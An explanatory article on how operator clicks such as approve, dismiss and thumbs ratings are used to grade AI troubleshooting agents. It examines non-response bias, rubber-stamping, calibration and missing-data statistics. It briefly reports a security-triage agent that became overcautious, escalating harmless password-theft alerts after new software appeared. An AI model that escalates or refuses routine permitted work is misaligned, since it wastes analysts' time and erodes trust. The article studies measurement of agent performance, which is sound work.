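# Biases in operator verdicts used to grade deployed AI agents

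## How an operator's click becomes a grade

Companies that run large software systems now hand part of their troubleshooting to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to query other systems, read the results and choose a next step. When a website goes down, a build fails or a security alert fires, the agent investigates and gives the operator, the person on duty, a diagnosis, a proposed fix or a recommended action. The operator has to deal with the problem anyway and may press a button along the way, such as approve, dismiss, thumbs up or thumbs down, but often presses nothing.

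The company stores these responses, called operator verdicts, and some teams count them as grades. The clicks take almost no effort to collect, they come from people who know the system, and there is often no other record of whether the agent was right. But a verdict records what an operator did with a suggestion in the middle of a shift. Whether the suggestion was correct depends on what had actually broken, so the two may not match.

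### One incident, from alert to dashboard

Suppose that at 2:47 a.m., one checkout in ten at an online shop starts to fail. When the failure rate crosses a threshold, the monitoring system phones the on-call engineer and starts an AI agent. The agent pulls the error logs, finds that requests are timing out while waiting for a database connection, and searches for recent changes. It finds that a deployment at 2:20 changed the database settings. Within two minutes, it posts a report on the incident ticket that blames the deployment with high confidence and recommends rolling it back.

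Real agents work much like this. *AWS DevOps Agent*, an AWS re:Post guide to Amazon's own product, describes an investigation that starts automatically when the alert fires. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that worked on live tickets for a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds. The template for its report includes a root cause, a confidence level of high, medium or low, supporting evidence and recommended actions. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, advertises that its agent often finishes before the engineer has opened a laptop.

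The shop's engineer reads the report on a phone at 2:55. The report has two buttons below it, Approve and Dismiss. The engineer rolls the deployment back, the failures stop by 3:10, and at 3:20 the engineer presses Approve and goes back to bed. On another night, the same engineer might have gone to bed without pressing either button.

A week later, at 2:47, the alert fires again, although the old version is still in place. Somebody looks at the database and finds a weekly reporting job that locks the orders table for about twenty minutes. The week before, the job had finished on its own just as the rollback went through. The deployment had nothing to do with the outage, and the agent's diagnosis was wrong. The team moves the job to another server and writes up what happened, but nobody changes last week's click. At the end of the month, a dashboard divides approvals by all clicks and labels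 the result "Accuracy", so the wrong diagnosis counts as a success.

### Why the cause is often unknown at the time of the click

On-call work makes hasty judgments hard to avoid. Engineers take turns being reachable day and night, and whoever is on duty must start work within minutes of a page (an urgent automated call or message). Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company organises such shifts, gives typical limits of 5 minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The shorter limit is needed because a service that must be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. The chapter also warns that stress pushes people toward quick, habitual answers. For example, an engineer whose last three pages had the same cause is tempted to assume that the fourth does too.

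Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for a root cause and first get the system working as well as it can, by sending traffic elsewhere, say, or switching off parts of the system. It compares them to pilots, who learn to fly the airplane before they troubleshoot it. Google puts the average work on an incident at six hours, including root-cause analysis, the repair, and follow-up such as fixing bugs and writing the postmortem, a written account of what went wrong.

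Sometimes the six hours aren't enough to establish the cause either. The surest way to prove that a factor caused a failure is to reproduce the failure at will, which in a live system may mean another outage. The failure may also have required several conditions at once, none of which would have caused it alone. Google concedes that, for these reasons, engineers can often find only "probable causal factors". Symptoms are also a poor guide to the cause. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes how on-call engineers at Microsoft have to gather fresh logs and measurements for each incident, because a hardware failure, a network fault and a software bug can all produce the same symptoms.

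In the AWS trial, the agent commented in seconds, but the average time to resolve tickets raised by automatic alarms ranged from under one day to almost 13 days, depending on the week. Resolution time is only a rough proxy for diagnosis time. D'Antonio and Xie wanted to measure diagnosis time directly, but their ticketing system did not record when anyone worked out the cause.

The engineer at the online shop clicked at 3:20, 33 minutes after the alert, and the truth became known a week later. At best, the click records what the engineer believed at the time.

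### What each kind of verdict records

Approve and dismiss buttons are only one way to collect verdicts. Operators answer different questions under different designs, and the button labels may not show which question they are answering.

| Verdict | What it literally records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Somebody liked or disliked the answer enough to react | Which part of the answer earned the reaction |
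| "Accurate" or "inaccurate" | The operator's belief about the finding at that moment | Whether the operator checked, and whether the belief held up |
| Resolve or dismiss | The operator took the item off the list of open work | Whether the finding was right |
| Merging or rejecting a proposed fix | The team did or did not take this change into its code | Whether the diagnosis behind the change was right |
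| Triage grade | An analyst's view of whether a security alert pointed to something real | Whether the agent's account of the alert was right |

One product may collect several of these signals. Mendral's agent for failed builds collects merges, dismissals, thumbs ratings and requests to look again, as Alba explains in *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right*.

Uber's Genie, an assistant that answers engineers' questions in chat channels, shows how much the wording of feedback buttons matters. Zhu, Fu and Li (2024), in *Genie*, list four buttons. "Resolved" means that the answer fully settled the issue, and "Helpful" means that it helped in part. "Not Relevant" means that the user needs a person, for instance to review code. "Not Helpful" covers an answer that is "wrong or not relevant", so the clicks alone can't distinguish a false answer from a true one that missed the point. The clicks go into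 a database table and then to a dashboard. Zhu and colleagues report a "helpfulness rate" of 48.9% but don't say which buttons count toward it. The people clicking had also asked the question, unlike an engineer who gets an unrequested diagnosis during an outage.

Helpfulness and correctness can differ for good reasons. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at Westermo, a maker of network equipment, to rate agents' reports on two real test failures separately for perceived correctness and usefulness. In the discussion afterwards, the practitioners repeatedly described the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts, because it pointed them to the relevant logs before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. An operator who gives such a report a thumbs up may be sincere even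 if the cause it names is wrong.

In security work, Microsoft requires analysts who close an incident in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, to choose one of five classifications: a true positive, a benign positive (suspicious but expected), a false positive from faulty alert logic, a false positive from incorrect data, or undetermined. The last option lets an analyst record uncertainty, which approve and dismiss buttons alone do not. But these classifications describe the alert, not the work of an agent that investigates it. If an agent correctly reports a false alarm, the analyst's "false positive" confirms the agent's finding, and a dashboard that counted every false positive as a failure would wrongly penalize the agent.

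### What companies use the record for

Oper者 feedback is most visibly used as a score. *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, a set of slides by Papapanagiotou, an Amazon engineer, sets a target of at least 70% "helpful rate" for an incident agent and lists "human feedback success rate" among the measures of how it performs its tasks. Such scores can be used to compare successive versions of an agent. Feedback can also inform that comparison indirectly. Datadog turns customers' feedback into test cases and tracks how successive versions do on them, as Barton describes in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (an SRE is a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep services running).

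Past verdicts can also affect how much an agent may do alone. Mendral's agent opens a fix on its own initiative only when its stated confidence is 90 or more, and Alba plans to calibrate that figure against how engineers resolved earlier findings. This use requires more accurate verdicts than comparing two versions of an agent does. If the clicks overstate both versions' accuracy equally, the better one may still score higher, but a rule such as "act alone above 95% accuracy" is reliable only if the measured accuracy is correct.

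Verdicts are also used for training, which here means any change to an agent's later behaviour. AWS's agent builds what the company calls learned skills from the findings that teams mark accurate or inaccurate. Security products did something similar before the current agents arrived. Saban (2022), in *Reduce time to response with classification*, described analysts' classifications as one way Microsoft learns about the quality of its detections. In Cortex XDR, a rival product, closing an incident as a true or false positive affects how the software handles and scores later ones, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts*. A mistaken verdict used for training affects the agent's behaviour as well as the statistics. If the shop's agent had been trained on that Approve, it would have learned to blame deployments a little more readily.

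### Three yes-or-no quantities

Three quantities, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), are enough to keep the steps apart.

Correctness, Y, is 1 if the suggestion was factually correct and 0 if it wasn't. Response, R, is 1 if the operator gave any verdict and 0 if they gave none. The verdict, V, is 1 for an approval and 0 for a dismissal, and has no value when R = 0. In the shop's incident, the operator approved an incorrect suggestion, so Y = 0, R = 1 and V = 1.

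Someone has to choose the standard for Y. AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* describes a strict one for tests in which the developers plant the fault themselves, for example by deploying a change that removes a service's permission to write to storage. The agent passes only if it names the faulty deployment and traces the failure to the missing permission with the right evidence. In a real outage nobody has planted the fault, and people can disagree about how deep a diagnosis must go. An early version of Datadog's agent explained a crash by saying that a process had run out of memory. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford call this answer "superficially correct" because unusually large messages had used up the memory. Whether it gets Y = 1 depends on the standard, so the standard has to be set before anyone counts correct diagnoses.

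The reader of a dashboard wants P(Y=1), the share of all suggestions that were correct. The dashboard shows P(V=1 | R=1), where the bar means "given that". This is the share of approvals among the suggestions that received a verdict. Coverage is P(R=1), the share of all suggestions that received a verdict.

Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 investigations and gets 8,000 right, so P(Y=1) is 80%. If operators judged every one correctly, they would approve 8,000 and dismiss 2,000, and the dashboard would show 80%. If they judged only 1,000 investigations, picked at random, and made no mistakes, the expected figure would still be 80%, with some sampling error.

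Away from that ideal, the dashboard's figure is a mixture:

P(V=1 | R=1) = P(V=1 | Y=1, R=1) × P(Y=1 | R=1) + P(V=1 | Y=0, R=1) × P(Y=0 | R=1)

The grade is the average of the approval rates for correct and wrong suggestions, each weighted by how common such suggestions are among those that got a click. It equals the true accuracy if operators approve every correct suggestion they respond to, approve no wrong ones, and respond to correct and wrong suggestions at the same rate. Four distortions can break these conditions.

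- Selective non-response means that operators leave right and wrong suggestions without a verdict at different rates. It enters at R, before there is any verdict to misread, and pulls P(Y=1 | R=1) away from P(Y=1).
- Rubber-stamping means approving without checking, so that wrong suggestions win approval nearly as often as right ones. It enters at V and raises P(V=1 | Y=0, R=1).
- Anchoring means that an operator's judgement drifts toward the agent's answer because the operator saw that answer first. It enters between Y and V, while the operator is still making up their mind, and it too can raise the approval rate for wrong suggestions, even among operators who do check.
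- Outcome-independent dismissal means dismissing at the same rate whether the suggestion was right or wrong, for instance because somebody else had already fixed the problem. It enters at V and lowers P(V=1 | Y=1, R=1), so that correct suggestions count as errors.

Some of these push the dashboard up and others push it down, so an accurate figure is weak evidence that the clicks behind it are reliable. Suppose the operators in the example respond to all 10,000 suggestions without reading them and approve 80% at random. On average, they approve 6,400 of the 8,000 correct suggestions and 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong ones. The dashboard shows 80%, which is the agent's true accuracy, but the suggestions they dismissed are correct as often as the ones they approved.

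## Four views on what operator verdicts can show

Suppose operators at the online shop approve 80% of the diagnoses they respond to. People who build and study AI agents would use that number in different ways. Some would report it as the agent's score, because they care most about whether operators accept its work. Others would adjust it for the operators who never clicked, ask experts to re-examine some of the diagnoses, or look at what happened to the shop's systems afterwards. They disagree partly about whether the goal is a useful agent or a correct one, and partly about how well clicks measure either.

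### The verdict as the right standard

The case for taking verdicts at face value is that operators know things an outside judge doesn't, and that even a true answer does no good if nobody uses it. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a language model that hospital staff use inside patients' electronic records. Staff can click thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. Unell and colleagues argue that a system in daily use should be judged by whether users would reject its answers, whereas most tests of medical AI score answers for correctness. They accept that users sometimes reject correct answers, for instance because the style or level of detail doesn't suit their work, but they still want to predict those rejections because clinicians abandon tools they don't trust or can't act on.

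The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would reject an answer before the system gave it, so that the system could add a warning or decline to answer. The predictions improved when the model was given the user's role and department as well as the question. Rejection records are the right training data for this purpose, although Unell and colleagues call rejection a "noisy" sign that the user saw little value in the answer.

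In security work, the right response to an alert can depend on the company that receives it. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts an agent may close on its own. Analysts either dismiss an alert or escalate it for further work. Companies differ in which machines matter most to them, what counts as normal activity and how much risk they accept, so two of them can treat the same alert differently and both be right. The right response can also change within one company. A sign of a known attack may call for escalation one month, but analysts can dismiss it the next if the company has started blocking that attack at the edge of its network.

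For these reasons, Chen and colleagues use analysts' everyday decisions as the standard "rather than a universal ground truth". When two analysts decide differently about the same alert, they treat the conflict as a legitimate difference in context or standards, not as an error in the data. REFINE applies this approach by giving the agent written instructions. A language model drafts them from 100 past alerts of one type, then revises them where the agent's decisions differed from the analysts'. If two similar alerts received different decisions, the model must look for the circumstance that separates them and add it to the instructions. The final instructions must lead the agent to escalate every alert in the set that the analysts escalated. Among the versions that meet this requirement, the system picks the one that produces the most agreement with the analysts overall.

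Chen and colleagues tried this on four types of alert from a large company, testing the agent on 150 later alerts of each type. The agent again escalated everything the analysts had escalated for three of the types, and 81% for the fourth. It also became overcautious about one type, possible password theft. It agreed with the analysts on 91% of the older alerts of this type but only 54% of the later ones, mainly because new software was setting off harmless alerts of a kind it hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a system has to keep relearning from recent decisions.

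All of these figures measure agreement with analysts, so an agent that dismissed a real break-in would get credit for a correct decision if the analyst had dismissed it too. Chen and colleagues' safeguard is to spot-check alerts that the agent has closed and retrain it if even one should have gone to a person. But a spot check only helps if the checker can see that the kind of decision the analysts originally made was wrong, and that requires something beyond the record. REFINE also produces one set of instructions for the whole organisation, so if two analysts with the same facts have different standards, the instructions can't match both.

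Some people also defend verdicts by arguing that no better standard exists. Judgment Labs, which sells tools for monitoring agents, calls every correction "a vote" and argues that a team can't define success until it sees how people use the product.

### The precedent of bug-finding tools

Software companies were grading tools by people's reactions well before they had AI agents. Static analysis tools read a program's code without running it and warn about possible bugs. Google shows developers many of these warnings during code review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which developers took no positive action. A warning about a real bug therefore counts as a false positive if the developer doesn't act because the message was unclear, while a warning about a bug that isn't there doesn't count if the developer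 changes the code anyway to make it more readable.

Google says it uses this definition because developers react to a correct warning that they misread or consider trivial the same way they react to a false one. Too many of either make them lose confidence in the tool. The company therefore allows checks shown in code review an effective false-positive rate of up to 10%. People can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning, and the platform team switches off a check when the complaints pass a similar threshold.

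One of these checks drew complaints even though it was right every time. It flagged code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported that the check had miscounted, but in every case the developer had used a placeholder that the function didn't support. The team rewrote the warning to include the supported placeholder, and the complaints stopped. The complaints had shown that the warning wasn't helping developers, not that the check was wrong.

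Facebook took a similar approach, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). Its code changed too fast for people to judge every warning true or false, so the company tracked how often developers acted on warnings and which missed bugs turned up later. At first, one tool ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its bug reports to developers, who fixed almost none. When the team instead posted warnings during code review, developers fixed more than 70%. The analysis and its false-positive rate were the same in both cases, so the higher fix rate did not come from greater accuracy.

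Inaction is also poor evidence that a warning was wrong. In a week-long campaign in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, who worked on a similar tool at Amazon, add in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* that counting fixes favours warnings that are easy to act on. A developer can quickly remove a password from the code, but replacing a weak encryption method may take months because other systems must change too. Luo and colleagues point out that a developer who leaves such a warning alone may agree with it and plan to deal with it later.

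The precedent applies only partly to agents that investigate outages. A developer who receives a warning has the code in front of them and can often check the claim on the spot, while an on-call engineer may not learn the cause of an outage for days. Acting on a false claim also has different consequences. An unnecessary code change may still make the code easier to read, but the shop's unnecessary rollback left the reporting job in place to cause the next outage. Google itself is stricter about checks that can block a build, the step that turns code into a working program, and requires that they never stop correct code.

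### Verdicts as a biased sample

When some groups are more likely than others to answer a survey, pollsters keep the survey and give more weight to the groups that answered too rarely. People who want to correct operator verdicts propose a similar adjustment for missing clicks.

Suppose the shop's 80% comes from 80 approvals and 20 dismissals, and that operators respond to 5% of the diagnoses they consider right and 20% of those they consider wrong, because an annoyed person is more likely to click. Then the 80 approvals came from 1,600 diagnoses that operators considered right, and the 20 dismissals came from 100 they considered wrong. If operators had responded to all 1,700, the approval rate would have been about 94%.

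Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, defend a much more elaborate version of this idea. They argue that a company can learn roughly how people use its feedback buttons without knowing which answers were good. In their simulations, their best model usually came much closer to the truth than the raw average. If they are right, a company could get a usable estimate from data it already has, without paying experts to examine individual answers.

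The method depends on knowing how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond. In the shop's case, if both groups responded at the same rate, the right answer would be 80%, not 94%, and we can't tell from the clicks alone which is true. The method also depends on each click being reliable. In the simulations, every user who responded gave the correct rating. Real operators may approve a wrong diagnosis, and reweighting would then make the problem worse. If 20 of the 80 approvals went to wrong diagnoses, the calculation would count them as 400 successes.

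### Verdicts as measurements that need calibration

Medical researchers evaluate a new blood test by giving it to people whose condition they have established by a more reliable method. They measure how often the test detects the disease and how often it raises a false alarm. Once they know both rates, they can use even an imperfect test to help estimate how common the disease is. Researchers who study human labelling of data similarly check quick labels against careful, independent ones.

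The same approach would treat a click as a test for correctness. Suppose the shop asks experienced engineers to investigate a random sample of the diagnoses that received a verdict, without seeing the agent's answer or the operator's click, and they find that operators approved 90% of the correct diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones. An overall approval rate of 80% would then imply that 75% of the diagnoses with verdicts were correct, since 90% of 75 plus 50% of 25 is 80. The shop can keep collecting clicks, which take little effort, and interpret them using a small sample of more laborious investigations.

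Even people who prefer to correct verdicts statistically see a need for some independent judgements. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that directly testing their main assumption requires a set of answers of known quality. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) likewise treats expert human review as the standard for checking cheaper graders, such as language models that score an agent's work.

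One customer of Mendral, the company whose agent diagnoses failed builds, had merged only 1 of 14 fixes that the agent proposed with high confidence. Alba expected to find that the agent was overconfident and wrong. The team read three of the rejected fixes in detail and found all three diagnoses correct. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that this customer's rejections can't be read as a count of wrong diagnoses.

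Calibration needs a reference judgement that is better than the click. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task. That is reasonable for a task like identifying the cause of an outage, because there is a fact to discover, even if finding it takes a week. Agreement is harder to require on whether an alert deserved an analyst's time. If Chen and colleagues are right that analysts can legitimately differ on that, a second analyst's opinion isn't necessarily a better standard than the first one's.

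### Other evidence before verdicts

Many people who build agents would rather check what happened than rely on what someone thought of the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For agents already in use, the company recommends turning user-reported failures into repeatable tests, each with a known solution. It says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start.

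In this approach, the team uses an operator's complaint to find a case, then decides for itself what went wrong. Alba describes this process at Mendral. When feedback suggests that an investigation went badly, engineers replay the whole session to find where the reasoning failed. The agent also reinvestigates some problems when new information arrives. In one case, it had blamed failed builds on import errors in a script, with 90% confidence. Eight days later, a second investigation found that the same errors appeared exactly 52 times per job, whether the job passed or failed. The machines running the failed jobs had lost contact with the server, probably because they ran out of memory. An engineer who saw the errors in the log might well have approved the first diagnosis.

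But later evidence also has gaps. Alba notes that Mendral can't cleanly repeat an old investigation, because by then someone may have fixed the code or restarted the machine. Tests built from complaints also leave out wrong answers that nobody noticed. And Mendral still uses operators' responses. Alba trusts merge rates least as a measure of accuracy, but the signals he trusts most include explicit dismissals of a problem as invalid, requests from engineers to look again, and later investigations that overturn the first diagnosis. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes a similar mixture at the automation company Zapier, which turns feedback into repeatable tests but sometimes leaves the final decision to real users.

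### Usefulness or correctness

| View | What it usually aims to measure | How it treats a click |
|---|---|---|
| Accept verdicts as the standard | Usefulness to the operator | As the answer itself |
| Correct for missing verdicts | Satisfaction among all users | As an honest answer from an unrepresentative group |
| Calibrate verdicts | Correctness | As a measurement with error rates to estimate |
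| Put other evidence first | Correctness | As a pointer to cases worth examining |

Morandi and Viswanathan, like Unell and colleagues, want to know whether people find the answers satisfactory, but the two groups disagree about the clicks. Morandi and Viswanathan expect the raw average to be badly wrong because the people who click are unusual. Even a perfect correction would produce the share of answers that people would call satisfactory, which may differ from the share that were true.

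Choosing usefulness as the goal doesn't make every verdict accurate either. The shop's engineer found the agent's report useful at 3:20 a.m. and would probably have taken that back a week later, when the outage returned. Over a longer period, a diagnosis's usefulness depends heavily on whether it is correct. Wrong answers that are useful are less common than correct answers that are not useful because they arrive too late or tell the operator something they already knew.

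The right goal depends on how the company plans to use the number. Acceptance is a sensible measure of whether operators benefit from having the agent's report. But if the company is deciding whether to let the agent roll back deployments alone, it needs to know how often the agent is right, because there will be no operator to ignore a bad suggestion.

### The facts that would favour each view

A company cannot determine by experiment which goal to choose. But once it has chosen correctness, the remaining disagreement is largely about five questions of fact.

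- Do operators respond to right and wrong suggestions at different rates, and can anyone find out what those rates are? If the rates differ but are known and the clicks are reliable, statistical correction should work. If nobody can learn the rates without judging individual suggestions, the company needs independent judgements anyway, which favours calibration.
- Do operators check before they approve? If they catch nearly all wrong suggestions, their verdicts can serve as the standard, at least where few are missing. If they approve some wrong suggestions but clearly fewer than right ones, calibration can recover the accuracy. If they approve both at almost the same rate, calibration fails too. With approval rates of 81% for correct suggestions and 78% for wrong ones, an overall rate of 80% implies an accuracy of 67%, but if the second figure is really 79%, the accuracy is 50%. The company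 would then have to rely on other evidence.
- Does seeing the agent's answer change what operators believe? If it has little effect, a careful operator's verdict is nearly as good as an independent one. If the effect is large, careful operators will share some of the agent's mistakes, and so will reviewers who have seen its answer. That would favour calibration against people who haven't seen it, or evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
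- Do operators dismiss wrong suggestions more often than right ones? If so, dismissals contain information about errors that correction or calibration can use. If operators mostly dismiss suggestions because they are busy or prefer another fix, the dismissals may still help a company make the agent more useful, but they say little about its accuracy.
- How often can a company establish the truth in some other way? If it can do so cheaply for most incidents, it has little reason to grade the agent by clicks. If it can do so only for a small random sample, calibration makes the best use of that sample. If it can almost never do so, it is left with the verdicts and whatever statistical correction it can justify.

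## Whether missing verdicts distort the record and whether statistics can correct it

Most suggestions never get a verdict. Mendral's agent for failed builds completed 35,305 investigations in 60 days, and engineers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to 70 of them. Alba gives the coverage as 0.14%, but 70 out of 35,305 is about 0.2%. Alba writes that engineers "don't click feedback buttons" and instead mark a finding as resolved, dismiss it or merge the fix.

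Seventy ratings would be too few to reveal much about the agent even if Mendral had picked the investigations at random. If 80% of the ratings were thumbs up, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Mendral could shrink that margin by waiting for more ratings, but this wouldn't correct any bias caused by engineers choosing which investigations to rate. Their choices may have depended on whether the agent was right.

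### Who clicks

The hospital staff in Unell and colleagues' study rated answers more often, but still only 1.6% of the time (1,196 of 74,729) between September 2025 and April 2026. Residents (doctors in training) used the system a lot but seldom rated its answers. Registered nurses rated them far more often, as did staff in primary care and on inpatient wards.

These differences matter because the groups also gave different verdicts. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Together they rejected 20% of the answers they rated. If the two groups had asked the same number of questions and these ratings were typical of each, the rejection rate across all their questions would be 46%.

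Ten ratings are too few to show why the physicians rejected so many of the answers they rated. Those who gave a reason complained of false information or missing clinical detail, and Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more specific answers than nurse practitioners do. But the physicians may also have rated only the answers that annoyed them. Unell and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may over-represent strong reactions and leave the effect to future work.

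Coverage also depends on what a company counts as a verdict. Alba's breakdown of Mendral's findings by status covers 8,885 findings, of which teams had resolved or dismissed about 80%. A company that counts those actions has far fewer missing verdicts than one that counts only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, although resolving a finding isn't the same as confirming it.

### Three ways for a verdict to be missing

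In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reasons for missing data. Statisticians now distinguish three situations, which look like this for operator verdicts:

- Verdicts are missing completely at random if the chance of getting one has nothing to do with the case. A logging fault that deleted half of all verdicts by chance would have this effect. The surviving verdicts would be a smaller but fair sample.
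- Verdicts are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the company has recorded. Engineers may respond less at night, and the agent may also do worse at night. But if right and wrong suggestions made at the same hour get verdicts at the same rate, the company can correct the record by hour.
- Verdicts are missing not at random (MNAR) if right and wrong suggestions get verdicts at different rates even after the company has allowed for everything it recorded.

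*Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives a medical example of data missing not at random (MNAR), in which patients in poor health are less likely to return a health questionnaire than healthier patients with the same recorded characteristics.

The names can be confusing because "missing at random" allows strong patterns in who responds. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that researchers had used the term in two senses, one covering only the gaps that actually occurred and the other covering every gap that could have occurred. Rubin's paper used the first sense and didn't mention "missing completely at random".

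*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) explains that the middle condition gets the most attention because it is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps. It can't be tested using the incomplete data alone. To check whether right and wrong suggestions get verdicts at the same rate, a company would have to know which unrated suggestions were right.

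### How selective silence changes the approval rate

The size of the distortion follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of all suggestions that are correct, r1 the share of correct suggestions that get a verdict, and r0 the share of wrong suggestions that get one. Assume for now that operators who respond always judge correctly, so that every correct suggestion with a verdict is an approval and every wrong one is a dismissal. Approvals then make up p × r1 of all suggestions, and dismissals make up (1 − p) × r0. The dashboard shows approvals as a share of both:

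approval rate = p × r1 / (p × r1 + (1 − p) × r0)

Suppose an agent gets 8,000 of 10,000 investigations right. If operators respond to 1% of its correct suggestions and 5% of its wrong ones, they leave 80 approvals and 100 dismissals. The dashboard then shows 44% accuracy, although the agent is right 80% of the time. If the response rates are reversed, operators leave 400 approvals and 20 dismissals, and the dashboard shows 95%.

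The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of successes per failure:

approval odds = (p / (1 − p)) × (r1 / r0)

The agent's true odds of being correct are 4 to 1, or 80%. When correct suggestions get verdicts one-fifth as often as wrong ones, the odds on the dashboard fall to 4 to 5, or 44%. Only the ratio of the two response rates matters here. If operators responded to 10% of correct suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, the share of suggestions with verdicts would rise from 1.8% to 18%, but the dashboard would still show 44%. A campaign to get more verdicts therefore makes the figure more accurate only if it brings the two rates closer together.

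Comparisons between versions of an agent still work if the ratio stays the same, because both versions' odds change by the same factor. A rise from 44% to 55% on the dashboard would mean true accuracy had gone from 80% to about 86%. But the ratio can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a new layout made operators less likely to dismiss wrong suggestions, so that r0 fell from 5% to 2%, the dashboard would jump from 44% to 67% without any improvement in the diagnoses.

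### Which way on-call work pushes the figure

Neither Mendral's figures nor Stanford's show whether wrong answers attract more clicks than right ones, and other kinds of survey offer no general rule about who responds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites research showing that people with extreme opinions are more likely to review products online. But in surveys of earnings, the highest and lowest earners are the least likely to answer.

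On-call engineers probably respond more often to wrong suggestions than to correct ones. A bad diagnosis wastes their time during an incident, and dismissing it lets them complain or warn a colleague. After a good diagnosis, they can apply the fix and have little reason to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan likewise assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback than satisfied ones.

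But a wrong diagnosis also leaves the engineer with an outage to fix. By the time somebody finds the real cause, the agent's report may be fifty messages up the ticket, and a different engineer may be on duty, with no reason to go back and grade it. If nobody discovers the error, nobody will dismiss the diagnosis because of it. In some products, the engineer also presses Approve to tell the agent to go ahead, so nearly every accepted suggestion produces an approval, while the engineer can reject a suggestion by ignoring it, which leaves no verdict.

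Which verdicts are missing probably depends more on what the button does than on the operator's mood. A thumbs button does nothing for the person pressing it, so operators are likely to press it out of annoyance, and dismissals will tend to be over-represented. If the button carries out the fix, approvals will tend to be over-represented instead. A company that replaced the first kind of button with the second could see its approval rate rise from about 44% to about 95% and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved enormously.

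### Why the clicks can't reveal the accuracy

Now suppose the shop has only its record: 10,000 investigations, 80 approvals and 100 dismissals. Very different agents could have produced it.

| Share of suggestions correct | Response to correct ones | Response to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

In every row, the expected counts are 80 approvals and 100 dismissals. The shop would have to work out three unknowns, p, r1 and r0, from the two numbers the record provides, p × r1 and (1 − p) × r0. With ten times as many investigations, the shop would record about 800 approvals and 1,000 dismissals, and all four rows would still fit equally well.

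More sophisticated models have the same problem. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any MNAR model of a dataset has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about the missing values, which nobody can check. In the table, the 44% row is such a counterpart to the other three. A model's good fit to the feedback data is therefore no evidence that its accuracy estimate is right.

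Without assuming anything about response rates, the shop can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of correct suggestions. If all 9,820 suggestions without a verdict were wrong, only 80 of 10,000 were correct, or 0.8%. If they were all correct, the share was 99%. The gap between these bounds is 98.2 points, which equals the share of suggestions without a verdict. With the response rates swapped, the bounds are 4% and 99.8%.

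Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong show that nobody can narrow such bounds without further information or assumptions, which has made the bounds unpopular. The statistician William Cochran used them for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski later revived them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) warns against the "lure of incredible certitude", the temptation to adopt indefensible assumptions because they produce a single number.

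For the shop's thumbs, the bounds show only that the record by itself contains almost no information about accuracy. Bounds are more useful when coverage is high. Of the 8,885 findings in Alba's breakdown, teams had resolved 3,920 and 1,749 were still open. If teams eventually resolve or dismiss every open finding, the share resolved will be between 44% and 64%. That range is wide but still rules out most possible values, although it describes what teams do with findings and not whether the findings are correct.

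Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong propose narrowing the bounds by having a language model assess every case, rated or not. Suppose a model reads all 10,000 of the shop's investigations and marks each diagnosis as convincing or not. It marks 90% of the approved diagnoses as convincing, 30% of the dismissed ones, and 78% of all diagnoses. If it treats unrated diagnoses the way it treats rated ones, then 80% of all diagnoses must be correct, because 90% of 80 plus 30% of 20 is 78. The model can make many mistakes, as long as its error rates are the same for rated and unrated diagnoses.

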